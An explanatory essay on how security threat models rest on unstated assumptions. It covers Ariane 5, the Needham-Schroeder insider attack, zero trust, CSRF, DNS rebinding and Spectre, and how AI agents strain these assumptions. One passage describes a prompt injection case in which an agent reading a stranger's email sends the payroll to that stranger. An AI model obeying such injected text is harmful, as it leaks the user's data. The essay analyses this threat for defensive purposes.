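# How AI agents break the assumptions behind existing security threat models

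## What a threat model takes for granted

A threat model is a statement of what someone wants to protect, whom they want to protect it from, and what they assume about those attackers and the environment. Engineers write threat models for software, network protocols and business processes, preferably before they build anything. Nearly every security system is vulnerable to a sufficiently dedicated and well-resourced attacker, as Rescorla and Korver pointed out in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (2003). Designers therefore use a threat model to choose which threats to address and to put the rest explicitly out of scope.

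Most current threat models were written when the only actors were people and ordinary programs. AI agents are systems built on an AI model that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps on someone's behalf. They now log in to the same systems, read the same files and send the same requests. Some of what designers assumed about people and ordinary programs is false of agents.

### An office file server

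A hypothetical accounting firm has twelve employees and one file server. The server holds a payroll folder, a folder of client contracts and some templates that everyone uses. The firm wants the payroll to stay private and the contracts to stay as the clients signed them.

Each employee has an account, which is a principal, the term for a person or program that a system recognises and grants rights to. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, also defines the principal in its glossary as the unit of accountability. If a contract disappears, the firm finds the responsible account in the log and talks to its owner.

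A trust boundary runs between the office network and the server. It is a line where the system must check any data or requests that cross it. The server checks a password to establish who is asking, then looks up whether that principal is on the list for the folder. The firm keeps those lists short, following least privilege, the rule that each actor gets only the rights its task needs. The payroll clerk, for example, can open the payroll but not the contracts. Once a request has passed these checks, the server does not check why the clerk wants the file.

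The firm also has an adversary model, the part of a threat model that covers what an attacker can and cannot do. In this model, the attacker is a stranger on the Internet who can send the server any message and guess at passwords, but has no account and no key to the server room. (Rescorla and Korver use "threat model" to mean only the capabilities that designers assume an attacker can deploy, which is the adversary model here.) An actor type is a class of people or programs that share abilities, motives and costs, such as strangers or employees.

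Now the payroll clerk sets up an AI agent to file invoices. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that the term "AI agent" has no settled definition, but its working description is a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The clerk lets the agent work under the clerk's own login. This is delegation, letting a program act with some or all of a user's rights. The server's log still shows one principal, but the firm can no longer assume that whoever uses the clerk's account is the clerk.

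### Four kinds of assumption

Assumptions about an actor fall into four kinds, and ordinary life is full of all of them.

- Who can act: a hotel lays out breakfast in an unlocked room because only guests come down to that floor in the morning.
- What they are able to do: a child-resistant cap works because a small child cannot push and twist at the same time.
- What they want or fear: a farmer leaves eggs and an open cash box by the road, counting on neighbours who would hate to be seen taking eggs without paying.
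- What acting costs them: a manufacturer promises a rebate by post and budgets for few claims, since the form takes half an hour to fill in.

The accounting firm relies on all four assumptions. It assumes that twelve people use the server, that a clerk can read a few dozen documents in an afternoon, that the clerk would rather keep the job than sell the payroll data, and that nobody has weeks to spend comparing every contract with every invoice to find one worth altering. The invoice agent challenges each assumption because it is an additional actor using an existing account, it reads faster than the clerk, it has no job to lose, and an extra hour of its reading may cost the firm very little.

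Distinguishing these kinds of assumption is useful because they need different repairs. A firm that was wrong about who can act needs better identification, but that may not help a firm that was wrong about what people fear, because the right person was logged in the whole time. The kinds also differ in how much of them ends up in software. Password checks and access lists encode assumptions about who may act and what they may do. The file server's code contains nothing about the clerk's salary or the tedium of reading contracts, though these may protect the payroll more than the password does.

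### Why nobody notices

Suppose the firm tests its server every month. The tests confirm that the server rejects a wrong password and that the clerk's account can open the payroll but not the contracts folder. They pass both before and after the agent arrives, because they cover only the code, which hasn't changed. The agent's arrival made an assumption about the people in the office false, but the tests don't check that assumption.

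Writing such assumptions down would at least let people reread them. OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, a standard reference among software developers, includes in a threat model a list of assumptions that people can check or challenge as threats change. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide*, written for the groups that specify web technology, also calls for listing assumptions. In practice, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) observed in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* that the assumptions people make while working through STRIDE, a widely used checklist of threat types, usually stay implicit.

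The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket is an unusually well-documented case of an unwritten assumption that stopped being true. The case comes from safety engineering and involved no attacker. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up about forty seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had reused the unit's design and software from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. One routine in that software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767.

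The engineers knew that such conversions could overflow. They had found seven variables at risk and protected four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. But Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4 in early flight. The value overflowed in a routine that served no purpose after lift-off, and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down one 72-millisecond cycle earlier.

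The Board found no justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected. The project partners had all agreed to the decision, but the volume of documentation left it "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. The full-system simulations used software in place of the unit. A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes an instruction to identify all implicit assumptions in the code and its supporting documents about the values the equipment supplies.

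The comparison with security is imperfect, and most of the differences make security look worse. The engineers had an obvious moment to recheck their assumptions when they moved their software to a new rocket, but the accounting firm made no such move. The false assumption about velocity also destroyed the rocket publicly on its first flight, whereas a false assumption about a clerk may do no harm until somebody exploits it, and that person has every reason to keep quiet.

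### Gligor's argument

Virgil Gligor, a computer security researcher then at the University of Maryland, considered this sort of gap normal for the field. In a series of talks between 2005 and 2007, including *On the Evolution of Adversary Models for Security Protocols* (2006), he argued that adversary models "seem to be perpetually out of date". New technologies bring vulnerabilities that make new attacks possible, and designers are better at handling known attacks than at anticipating others. The models therefore omit attacks that have become possible, and they sometimes still include attacks that newer technology has made impractical.

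Gligor's *Handling New Adversaries in Secure Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, a short position paper, examines what the usual threat model takes for granted when it is applied to networks of small wireless devices left in hostile places. The usual adversary in protocol analysis, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in the early 1980s, can read, block, replay and insert messages on every link. It can exchange messages with any legitimate participant and use the replies to work out secrets. It can also be a registered participant itself, the power that mattered in the case of the Needham–Schroeder protocol. But it cannot physically capture a device. An attacker who can do that may read out the device's keys, copy them into other devices and put those devices into the network as apparent members.

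A second family of models, called Byzantine, does allow for captured devices, but only up to a fixed share of the network, such as a third when messages are not authenticated. Gligor objected that far fewer captures could do substantial damage, and that a real attacker has no reason to stop at the threshold. Gligor called the protocols that fell to such attacks "perfectly sensible and otherwise correct". Their proofs were still valid, but they assumed an adversary that was no longer the relevant threat.

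A protocol can therefore be called secure only against a specified adversary. Gligor wrote that without a precise definition of the adversary, nobody can say which threats a secure protocol addresses, and that any analysis tool that relies on an old definition will miss the new attacks.

The evidence for the word "perpetually" is limited. *On the Evolution of Adversary Models in Security Protocols* (Gligor, 2007) distinguishes only three periods: shared computers in the 1960s and 1970s, networks from the 1970s to the 1990s, and sensor networks after 2000. The position paper examines only the last change in any detail, and it gives examples of missed attacks but none of wasted defences. It seems safer to claim that models fall behind by default and stay behind until somebody reviews them.

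### The Internet's standard threat model

People did re-examine one prominent threat model, but they could not agree on what they found. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes technical standards for the Internet in numbered documents called RFCs, each of which must have a section on security. RFC 3552, Rescorla and Korver's guidelines for writing those sections, sets out the threat model that writers should start from.

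The Internet threat model in RFC 3552 assumes that an attacker has nearly complete control of the communications channel, and can read any packet and remove, change or forge packets without detection. It also assumes that the computers at the two ends have not been compromised. In the accounting firm's case, the attacker controls the cable between the clerk's laptop and the server, but not the laptop. Rescorla and Korver made the second assumption because protection against an attack from a compromised end-system is "extraordinarily difficult", although designers can limit the damage. The choice suited 2003, when many passwords and credit card numbers still crossed the network unencrypted and a thief could steal them just by listening. RFC 3552 also states the assumption explicitly, so others can quote it and object.

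Jari Arkko of Ericsson and Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin objected, first in separate drafts in 2019 and then together. Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, called the 2003 model still valid but no longer sufficient on its own. They attributed this partly to the model's success. Encryption had spread to most traffic in many networks, so attackers had moved to easier targets: devices, the supply chain, and the large central services that hold everybody's data. They argued that designers must now also protect people against endpoints that are compromised, malicious, or have interests that differ from the user's. The old model fits this last group least well, because these endpoints can act against the user without any break-in. For example, a mail provider that mines messages for advertising is running the software it meant to run.

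Their examples include home routers (a 2011 attack affected 4.5 million modems in Brazil), malware in curated app stores, and VPN providers that lie about which country they operate from. Arkko and Farrell's shorter restatement, *Internet Threat Model Evolution* (2020), turned the lesson into the principle of treating every component of a system as potentially untrustworthy and thinking through what happens if someone compromises it.

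Eric Rescorla was not persuaded, saying in a January 2020 exchange that RFC 3552 had recorded an existing consensus and that, for protocols which secure communication, it remains true that "you can't do much if you don't trust the endpoints" (quoted in Ted Hardie's reply, *Possible new IAB program on Internet trust model evolution*, 2020). Arkko and Farrell's examples do not really answer this, because they show that bad endpoints are common but not that the designer of an encryption protocol can do anything about them. Rescorla did concede that web browsers raise a new problem, since they run many untrusted programs on one machine and have to protect them from each other, and the 2003 text had almost nothing on the web. In his reply, Hardie saw a change of context more than a change of model, but warned that anyone who still treated the whole PC as the unit of analysis "might have a very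 bad time".

Both sides can be right, because they were using the assumption for different purposes. Rescorla's defence of it is sound as a decision about scope, which limits what the designer of an encryption protocol has to address. But for years it had been getting less accurate as a description of the machines people use. Readers go wrong when they mistake the scope decision for a description and conclude that a threat is rare because a respected document left it out.

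The dispute was never settled. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that oversees the Internet's overall design, had set up a programme to draft a possible update to RFC 3552. The IAB (2022) closed it, saying that the topic "continues to be important" and that work would continue by other means. Arkko and Farrell's draft expired. In November 2025, a draft on guidance for AI coding assistants submitted to the IETF (2025) still described analysis under RFC 3552 as compulsory for all IETF documents.

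AI agents strain the assumption in a way that neither side had discussed. Suppose the clerk's agent reads an email from a stranger and, through prompt injection (text that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction), sends the payroll to that stranger. The connection was encrypted, nobody had tampered with the laptop, and every program on it ran as its maker shipped it, so by the 2003 wording the end-system was arguably never compromised. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that agents change core assumptions, including the separation of code from data, the boundaries of authority and the predictability of what a program will do. They write from Perplexity, which runs such agents for millions of users, and from Purdue University. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that existing security frameworks were not built for agents.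 It holds that conventional controls still suit the environment in which an agent runs and the tools it can reach, but that the model itself fails in ways that are hard to predict.

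## Insiders: when the registered user is the attacker

The accounting firm's threat model assumes that the attacker is a stranger with no account. Many designers have made the same assumption, which leaves out insiders, who have legitimate access and may misuse it. The best-documented example of what can go wrong involves a 1978 protocol whose core is three short messages.

### Three messages

*Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) describes ways for two principals on a network to verify each other's identity. One of its protocols uses public-key encryption, in which each principal has a public key and a secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only Bob has the secret key that decrypts it.

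The protocol also uses nonces, random numbers that a principal generates for one run and never reuses, to protect against replay. As Paulson explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (2022), the first electronic car keys sent the same secret code every time, so a thief could record the signal and play it back later. An old recording doesn't work if each exchange depends on a new number.

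The full protocol has seven messages, but four of them only fetch public keys from a server. Once Alice and Bob have each other's keys, three remain. Na is Alice's nonce and Nb is Bob's.

1. Alice sends Bob {Na, Alice}, locked with Bob's public key. This proves nothing yet, because anybody could have sent it.
2. Bob sends Alice {Na, Nb}, locked with Alice's public key. Only Bob could have unlocked the first message, so the return of Na shows Alice that Bob is there.
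3. Alice sends Bob {Nb}, locked with Bob's public key. Only Alice could have unlocked the second message, so the return of Nb shows Bob that Alice is there.

These messages had no known attack for 17 years. Then, in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, Lowe (1995) considered an intruder who is also a registered user of the network, so other people may choose to start a session with the intruder.

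Alice starts an ordinary session with this user, Charlie, and sends her nonce, locked with Charlie's key. Charlie unlocks it, locks it again with Bob's key and sends it to Bob, who thinks it came from Alice. Bob locks his reply with Alice's key, so Charlie can't read it and forwards it to Alice. The reply looks exactly like the answer she is expecting from Charlie, so she unlocks it and sends Bob's nonce back to Charlie, who passes it on to Bob. Bob now believes he is in a session with Alice, who never tried to contact him. Lowe noted that if Bob is a bank, Charlie can now ask it to transfer £1,000 out of Alice's account.

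Nobody broke any encryption, and both honest parties followed the protocol. Bob's mistake is to conclude from the third message that Alice meant to talk to him, when it shows only that she decrypted his nonce.

In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe used a program that compares everything a model system can do with what a specification allows. The program confirmed that Alice can rely on the protocol to identify Bob. When Lowe tested whether Bob can rely on it to identify Alice, the program found the attack. It could do so only because Lowe had modeled the intruder as a registered user.

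In the repaired protocol, Bob includes his name in the second message, making it {Bob, Na, Nb}. If Charlie forwards that message to Alice, she sees Bob's name where she expects Charlie's and stops. Lowe found no attack on this version in a system with one Alice and one Bob, then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one.

Needham and Schroeder already understood the danger of leaving out a name. Their paper includes another protocol, based on shared keys, in which a server's reply to Alice names the person she asked to reach. They explained that without the name, an intruder could alter her request and connect her to somebody else. Lowe justified his repair with a design rule from a 1994 report that Needham had co-written. Needham and Schroeder probably left the name out of the second message of the protocol Lowe repaired because it made no difference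 against the outsiders they had in mind.

### What the inventors had assumed

Paulson, who knew Needham, writes that Needham was "jolly annoyed" by the finding, because the protocol did what he and Schroeder had set out to do. In their 1978 paper, Needham and Schroeder assume that an intruder can get into every communication path and can alter, copy, replay or forge messages. They also assume that each principal has a secure computer, much as RFC 3552 would 25 years later. They intend the protocol for "principals that choose to communicate securely". Paulson takes that phrase to exclude Charlie, and concludes that the protocol is correct by its own criteria.

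Needham described the assumption more plainly at a 1999 workshop. In the published version, *Keynote Address* (Needham, 2000), he recalled that he and Schroeder had been quite explicit that their principals worked as they were supposed to, meaning that the people were honest and the programs were correct. Everything around the principals was "thoroughly wicked".

The paper itself never lists honesty among its assumptions, so a reader has to infer it from the phrase about choosing to communicate securely. It also has a section on digital signatures, which people need because a sender may later deny a message or a recipient may alter it. Needham and Schroeder evidently knew that principals could lie, and set the possibility aside when they designed the handshake. Paulson admits that almost nobody seems to have noticed. The paper's last paragraph warns that such protocols can easily contain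 "extremely subtle errors" that everyday use would probably never reveal.

### Was it broken?

People sometimes confuse Lowe's attack with an older one on the shared-key protocol. In that protocol, Alice and Bob each share a secret key with a server, which makes a new session key for their conversation. Alice receives Bob's copy, encrypted so that only he can read it, and passes it on. Bob can tell that the server made the key, but not when. Needham and Schroeder saw the risk of a replay, so they had Bob send Alice a nonce encrypted with the session key, which she had to answer.

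In 1981, Denning and Sacco pointed out that this wasn't enough, because an intruder who had recorded an old exchange and since learned its session key could replay the recording and answer Bob's nonce. *Attacking Authentication Protocols* (Clark, 1996) describes two proposed repairs. Denning and Sacco suggested timestamps, and Needham and Schroeder suggested an extra handshake at the start.

This intruder needs an old key but no account. In *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols*, Canetti, Meadows and Syverson trace the two attacks to different assumptions. Needham and Schroeder assumed that old session keys would stay secret, which Denning and Sacco's attack contradicts. Needham and Schroeder also assumed that principals would only try to communicate securely with others they trusted, and Lowe's attack contradicts that.

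Anderson and Bond wrote in *Protocol Analysis, Composability and Computation* that the replay problem was "not necessarily an attack", because the protocol's inventors had claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders. This defence seems to suit Lowe's finding better than the replay problem, since a stranger who has worked out an old key is a dishonest outsider. Needham and Schroeder also thought the replay problem worth repairing. Anderson and Bond's broader question, whether a protocol is broken if it never claimed to resist insiders, applies to both cases.

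In the standard textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson says the shared-key case is still controversial almost 40 years later. He calls the view that Needham and Schroeder just got it wrong simplistic, and has some sympathy with Susan Pancho and Dieter Gollmann, who blame shifting assumptions. In 1978 computer security was about keeping bad people out, while designers now expect the enemy to be among the users. In *The Descent of BAN*, Paulson makes a similar point about Lowe's attack and adds that researchers had only recently recognised the danger from corrupt insiders.

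Needham was right in the narrow sense that the protocol did what the 1978 paper claimed. But anyone who used it on a network where strangers could register was relying on a false assumption and needed to know about Lowe's attack. An attack outside the stated assumptions matters if the attacker it requires exists where people use the system. Some published attacks fail this test, such as those Paulson mentions that work only if two nonces fit into a space made for one.

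Dishonest insiders easily pass identity checks. Anderson and Bond studied the secure hardware that banks use to handle PINs and found that a dishonest programmer could discover a customer's PIN with 15 to 25 requests that needed no special privileges.

### Inside the firewall

Office networks relied on a cruder version of the same trust. Google (2019) described the traditional arrangement in a blog post. An employee in the office, on the right network, could reach the company's services directly, while one at home or in a coffee shop often had to use a VPN, an encrypted connection into the office network. A firewall kept everybody else out, so being on the network served as evidence that someone belonged there.

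The firewall model was reasonable when staff worked on company computers in a locked building. It became less so as they started to use phones, laptops and cloud services elsewhere. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, an early paper on Google's replacement for the model, also noted that an attacker who breaches the perimeter has relatively easy access to the network behind it. SiliconANGLE (2018), a trade publication, linked Google's change of approach to a 2010 hack of its systems. An intruder who controls an honest employee's computer is already in the position of an insider.

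Google called its replacement BeyondCorp. *Enterprise Architecture Beyond the Perimeter*, by Monsch and Wagener of Google's security team, described the aim as removing privileges that people had only because of their network address. Google moved its internal applications onto the Internet and stopped trusting its own office network. *BeyondCorp* (2016), by Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, explains that access now depends on the device, its state and the person using it. To support these decisions, Google reorganised its job hierarchy to find out what access different workers needed each day, and built a master inventory of all their devices, according to SiliconANGLE.

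This approach became known as zero trust, a term coined by John Kindervag at the research firm Forrester. The main reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published as SP 800-207 by NIST, the US standards institute. It rules out trusting an account or a device merely because of where it is or who owns it. The system must check both the user and the device before it opens a session. Designers should assume that an attacker is already inside and apply least privilege, so that an intruder in one part of the network can't move freely through the rest.

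The old assumption is still common. Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeter defences, and said that no organisation could move to zero trust just by replacing technology. NIST's later guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, provides worked examples developed with 24 collaborators, but following it is voluntary.

Even a complete conversion to zero trust leaves a company roughly where Needham and Schroeder were in 1978. The company treats the network as hostile and makes all principals prove who they are, but one of them may still be a Charlie. Suppose the accounting firm adopts zero trust and its payroll clerk decides to sell the payroll file. The clerk has the right password and a healthy laptop, and needs the file for work. Least privilege keeps the clerk out of the client contracts, but the firm still loses the payroll. Rose and colleagues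 list insiders and stolen credentials among the threats to a zero trust system.

### Watching people

Paulson recalls meeting Robert Morris, then chief scientist of the US National Security Agency, at a 1997 workshop on protocols. Morris told him never to forget "the three B's: Burglary, Bribery and Blackmail". Paulson comments that none of these is relevant to cryptographic protocols, which is fair as a remark about the mathematics. But bribery and blackmail can turn an honest principal into a dishonest one, and many large organisations run insider-risk programmes to catch this and other kinds of misuse. In the United States, a 2011 executive order required federal agencies with classified computer networks to set up such programmes.

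Insider-threat programmes track signs of motive that an access list doesn't record, such as heavy debts, sudden unexplained wealth or an approach from a competitor. An employee who has just lost a promotion or faced a disciplinary hearing may want revenge, and one who is about to leave may be tempted to take the client list. Managers and colleagues are likely to notice these signs before any software does, so the programmes usually involve the personnel and legal departments as well as the security team.

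Software is more useful for spotting unusual working patterns. It can compare an account's activity with its past activity and with that of people in similar jobs. If a payroll clerk normally opens forty files a day and then copies four thousand on a Sunday night, somebody will probably ask why. A clerk whose AI agent files invoices overnight may be questioned too. Some banks also make staff in sensitive jobs take two uninterrupted weeks of leave, because whoever covers their work tends to discover any fraud that needs daily attention.

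Patterns can take a long time to emerge. Anderson describes a wave of "phantom withdrawals" from Dutch bank accounts in 1993. The banks insisted that their systems were secure until they noticed that many of the victims had used their cards at the same filling station near Utrecht. An employee there had been recording card details from the line behind the card reader and watching customers type their PINs. The engineers who wrote the standards in the early 1980s had assumed that only trustworthy places, such as bank branches, would operate card equipment. The industry failed to foresee the risk as banks gradually extended card payments to all kinds of shops.

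False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, five of whom are stealing data, and its monitoring flags four of the thieves and 2% of the honest staff. That is about 200 honest people, or fifty for every thief it catches. Most people with debts or a grudge never steal anything, and investigating them can create a new grievance.

So the programmes also rely on fear of being caught. Staff know the logs record their names. Where a company uses separation of duties, which requires two or more independent parties for a sensitive action, a thief also has to recruit a colleague, who may report the approach. The clerk risks losing a job and a career, and possibly spending years in prison, over a file that may not sell for much.

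## Browser scripts: when a stranger's code runs inside the network

The payroll clerk is named in the log and can be fired. Neither is true of the web programs that began running inside office networks in the mid-1990s. Until then, web pages were mostly text and pictures. In 1995 and 1996 Netscape, which made the leading browser, let pages include programs, in the form of Java applets and JavaScript. The browser downloaded these programs with the page and ran them without checking who had written them.

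Suppose the clerk visits a recipe site. The firm's firewall lets the site's script through because the clerk requested the page. The script then runs on the clerk's computer, behind the firewall, in a browser that is also logged in to the firm's bank, even though the site's owner has no account at the firm.

Early browsers could send requests to any address, inside or outside the office network. A reader commenting on LWN's *Firefox 150 released* (2026) recalls that a university's internal machines had ordinary public addresses then, so a browser had no good way to tell which ones were considered local. Another reader replied that there was no JavaScript at the time, so a page could do much less with those requests.

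### The same-origin policy

The browser's main defence against such scripts is the same-origin policy, which separates content from different sites. *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (Jackson, Barth and colleagues, 2009) defines two pages as having the same origin if their web addresses share a scheme (such as http or https), a host name and a port number, so amazon.com and amazon.co.uk are different origins, although one company owns both. A script can read and write freely within its own origin. It can generally send requests to other origins, but it can't read the replies.

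The recipe site's script therefore can't read the firm's bank balance, but it can make the browser send the bank a request. The ban on reading has some exceptions. For example, a page can learn the height and width of another site's image, and it can load and run another site's scripts, which browsers treat by convention as public libraries.

The policy works only under two other assumptions, neither of which is reliably true. The first is that sending a request is harmless if the sender can't see the response. The second is that a host name keeps referring to the same party's machines.

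### Requests the user never meant to send

A website usually recognises a logged-in user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends with its requests to that site. Traditionally, the browser attached the cookie no matter which page caused the request. If the recipe site triggered a request to the bank, the bank received it with the clerk's valid cookie and had no obvious reason to refuse it.

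This attack is cross-site request forgery, or CSRF. Peter W (2001) named it in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, a post to a security mailing list, and wrote that many web applications were fairly good at identifying users but "terrible at verifying origins and intent". In *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, Zeller and Felten (2008) traced the problem to the login, which shows that a request came from a certain user's browser but not that the user wanted it. Another name they list for the attack is "confused deputy", the general term for a program tricked into using its authority on someone else's behalf.

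Zeller and Felten looked at about ten popular websites and described serious vulnerabilities in four. One was ING Direct, then the fourth-largest savings bank in the United States, where a malicious page could have moved money out of a visiting customer's account. Encryption didn't prevent this, because the customer's own browser was sending the requests. All four sites appear to have fixed the problem. The researchers called such flaws simple to diagnose and fix, and said they persisted because developers had never heard of them. They searched a large library of computing papers and found four on request forgery and 72 on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in the target site itself.

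An ordinary image tag can trigger some forged requests without a script, and web pages had images before they had JavaScript. Scripts extended the attack to sites that accept changes only through a submitted form, because a script can submit the form without the user clicking anything.

*Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) found shortcomings in all three defences that sites commonly used at the time. The most popular was to put a secret value in the site's own forms and reject any request that lacked it. The same-origin policy stops other sites from reading the value. But developers often left it off the login form, so an attacker could quietly log a visitor in to the attacker's own account at a search engine and later read what the visitor had searched for. A simpler defence was to check the Referer header, which contains the address of the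 page a request came from. Barth and colleagues placed advertisements that made 283,945 browsers send requests to their servers, and found that networks often removed this header from unencrypted requests, apparently for privacy. They proposed a new Origin header that would identify the site but not the page.

Each website had to add these defences itself, and browser makers were slower to protect sites that had not. In 2020, 19 years after Peter W's post, Chrome began to withhold cookies by default from most requests that other sites start. It still sends cookies when a user follows an ordinary link. The developers of the programming language Go (2025) have since added built-in protection that relies on another header, which shows whether a request came from a different site. All browsers have sent this header only since 2023. These changes establish where a request started, but a site still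 has to infer that the user intended it, which is harder when an AI agent is operating the browser.

### Requests from inside the network

Many office systems still trust anything inside the firewall. Printers accept jobs from any internal machine, and servers often hold confidential documents without requiring a password. The same-origin policy should at least stop the recipe site from reading those documents.

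However, the policy identifies sites by host name, while computers connect to numerical addresses. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates between them, and whoever owns a domain controls its translation. In DNS rebinding, an attacker makes a domain they own refer first to their server and then to a machine on the visitor's network. The name hasn't changed, so the browser treats both machines as one origin and lets the attacker's script read the internal machine's replies. Researchers described the first such attack, which used a Java applet, in 1996.

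Jackson and colleagues measured what the attack would cost at scale. For three nights in April 2007, they ran an advertisement that tried to connect, through each viewer's browser, to a server in their laboratory, without the viewer having to click. The connection succeeded on 30,636 of 50,951 views, from 27,480 different Internet addresses. Half of the views lasted at least 32 seconds, and a quarter lasted more than four minutes. The advertisement cost 50 cents per thousand views, and about 54% of views gave the researchers the use of a new address, so 100,000 addresses would have cost about $93.

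The experiment shows how cheaply a stranger could use other people's IP addresses, but not how many office networks held anything worth reading, because the laboratory's server was the only target. Jackson and colleagues noted that if an attacker used one of these addresses to break in somewhere, the logs would implicate its owner. An employer that relies on such logs to deter its staff could accuse the wrong person.

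The makers of Flash and Java, the two browser plug-ins that made the attack most powerful, changed their products in response. Browsers already had a defence called pinning, which holds a name to one address for a while. But plug-ins kept separate records of addresses, and pinning for too long breaks sites that legitimately switch servers. Jackson and colleagues also recommended two measures outside the browser. An office's DNS server can refuse to translate outside names into internal addresses, and an internal server can reject requests addressed to a name it doesn't recognise. Many home devices did neither. *Stopping DNS Rebinding Attacks in the Browser* (2021) cites a 2010 study that found popular home routers vulnerable and a 2019 study that found three of four smart devices vulnerable.

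### Twenty years to a permission prompt

A page can do harm inside a network without reading anything. MDN's *Local network access*, a reference page for web developers, describes a common attack in which a site changes the settings on a visitor's router so that the router sends the visitor to fake websites. The attack is easier because many people never change their router's default password.

Mozilla's *Security/Features/Intranet CSRF Blocker* dates researchers' warnings about this weakness to around 2006. In 2006 a user called usenet, in *Mitigate CSRF attacks against internal networks*, asked Mozilla to stop public web pages in its Firefox browser from reaching private addresses. The request said "I can't currently think of any legitimate reason for a page to do this", but some websites opened programs on the user's own computer this way. Some Internet providers also gave their customers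 addresses from the private range, and many companies sent web traffic through an intermediary that hid the final address from the browser. One developer wrote a partial fix but wasn't sure what it would break, and the team decided not to delay Firefox 3 for it. In January 2016, Brian Smith recalled on a W3C mailing list that Mozilla had since tried a fix and had to withdraw it.

Google's first attempt, Private Network Access, required each device to approve connections from public sites. Chrome enforced a small part of it from 2021, but the full version proved hard to introduce, according to WICG's *Local Network Access*, the draft standard that replaced it. The new standard requires the user's permission instead, which also helps when the site and the local program are working together. FOSDEM's *Cleaning Up Local Mess* describes such a case from June 2025. Tracking scripts from Meta and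 Yandex had used connections within Android phones to follow millions of people across the web. Requiring the device's approval would not have protected them, because the program on the phone would have approved the connection.

Chrome introduced the prompt in version 142, on 28 October 2025. Firefox's release notes announced it for all users in April 2026, but LWN reported that Mozilla removed the announcement within a day or so. Firefox made the prompt the default in version 153, on 21 July 2026, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026). That was about 20 years after the request and 30 years after the first rebinding attack.

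The prompt replaces the assumption that internal requests come from insiders with the assumption that users can judge which sites should send them. *Local Network Access Standard*, a 2026 master's thesis by van Ieperen, found a way around the check and warned that unnecessary prompts may teach people to accept all of them. Some companies already tell users to accept the prompt. Beyond Identity, whose sign-in software needs a local connection, told customers to make sure they clicked "Allow". WICG says the standard can only mitigate these attacks and that router makers must still secure their own products.

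### Spectre

In January 2018, researchers at Google disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit a different failure in the same system. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work affects how quickly it can fetch some data afterwards. Spectre attacks use these timing differences to work out the contents of memory that a program isn't allowed to read.

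Browsers were especially exposed because they often ran pages from several sites in one process (a running program with its own area of memory). The browser's code checked that one page didn't read another's data, but even correct checks could fail because the processor might run the forbidden instruction before finishing the check.

The engineers behind Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, rewrote their threat model within months. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* (2018) assumes that "any active code can read any data in the same address space". Under this assumption, any site whose code runs in a process can read a password held there, even if the same-origin policy forbids it. The document gives the same warning about any software that runs code from several sources in one process and tries to keep them separate.

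The engineers considered several smaller fixes. They had been removing the code patterns that Spectre exploits, but some of the changes slowed the browser, and they thought it very likely impossible to find every such pattern in so large a program. The attack also needs a clock, so they considered making the browser's clocks less precise. But it was difficult to list every clock available to a web page, surprisingly coarse clocks still worked, and legitimate applications needed precise ones. They also discussed limiting risky features to sites the user was actively using, or asking the user's permission first. They had no plans to do either, partly because users tire of warnings and partly because this risk is hard to explain to them accurately.

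That left site isolation, which puts each site in its own process and relies on the operating system to separate them. In July 2018, Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* announced that it was on for 99% of Chrome's desktop users and used 10–13% more memory. This was six months after the disclosure, much faster than the local network prompt. But Google had been working on site isolation for several years for other reasons, and companies had been able to try it since Chrome 63, before the disclosure. Google could also make the change almost entirely within its own browser, while the prompt affected printers, routers and programs that other companies had built.

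The Chromium document describes gaps in site isolation. Google defines a site more broadly than an origin, so google.co.uk and maps.google.co.uk could still share a process. Many Android phones lacked the memory for site isolation, and on iPhones Chrome depended on Apple's defences. All sites still shared the process that handles graphics. The engineers didn't believe an attacker could exploit Spectre there, but invited evidence to the contrary. They excluded attacks between processes, since an application can do nothing if the hardware and operating system fail to keep processes apart. In March 2021, Chromium's developers called Spectre attacks "quite practical today" and asked website owners to mark which of their pages and files browsers should isolate, because browsers couldn't decide that alone.

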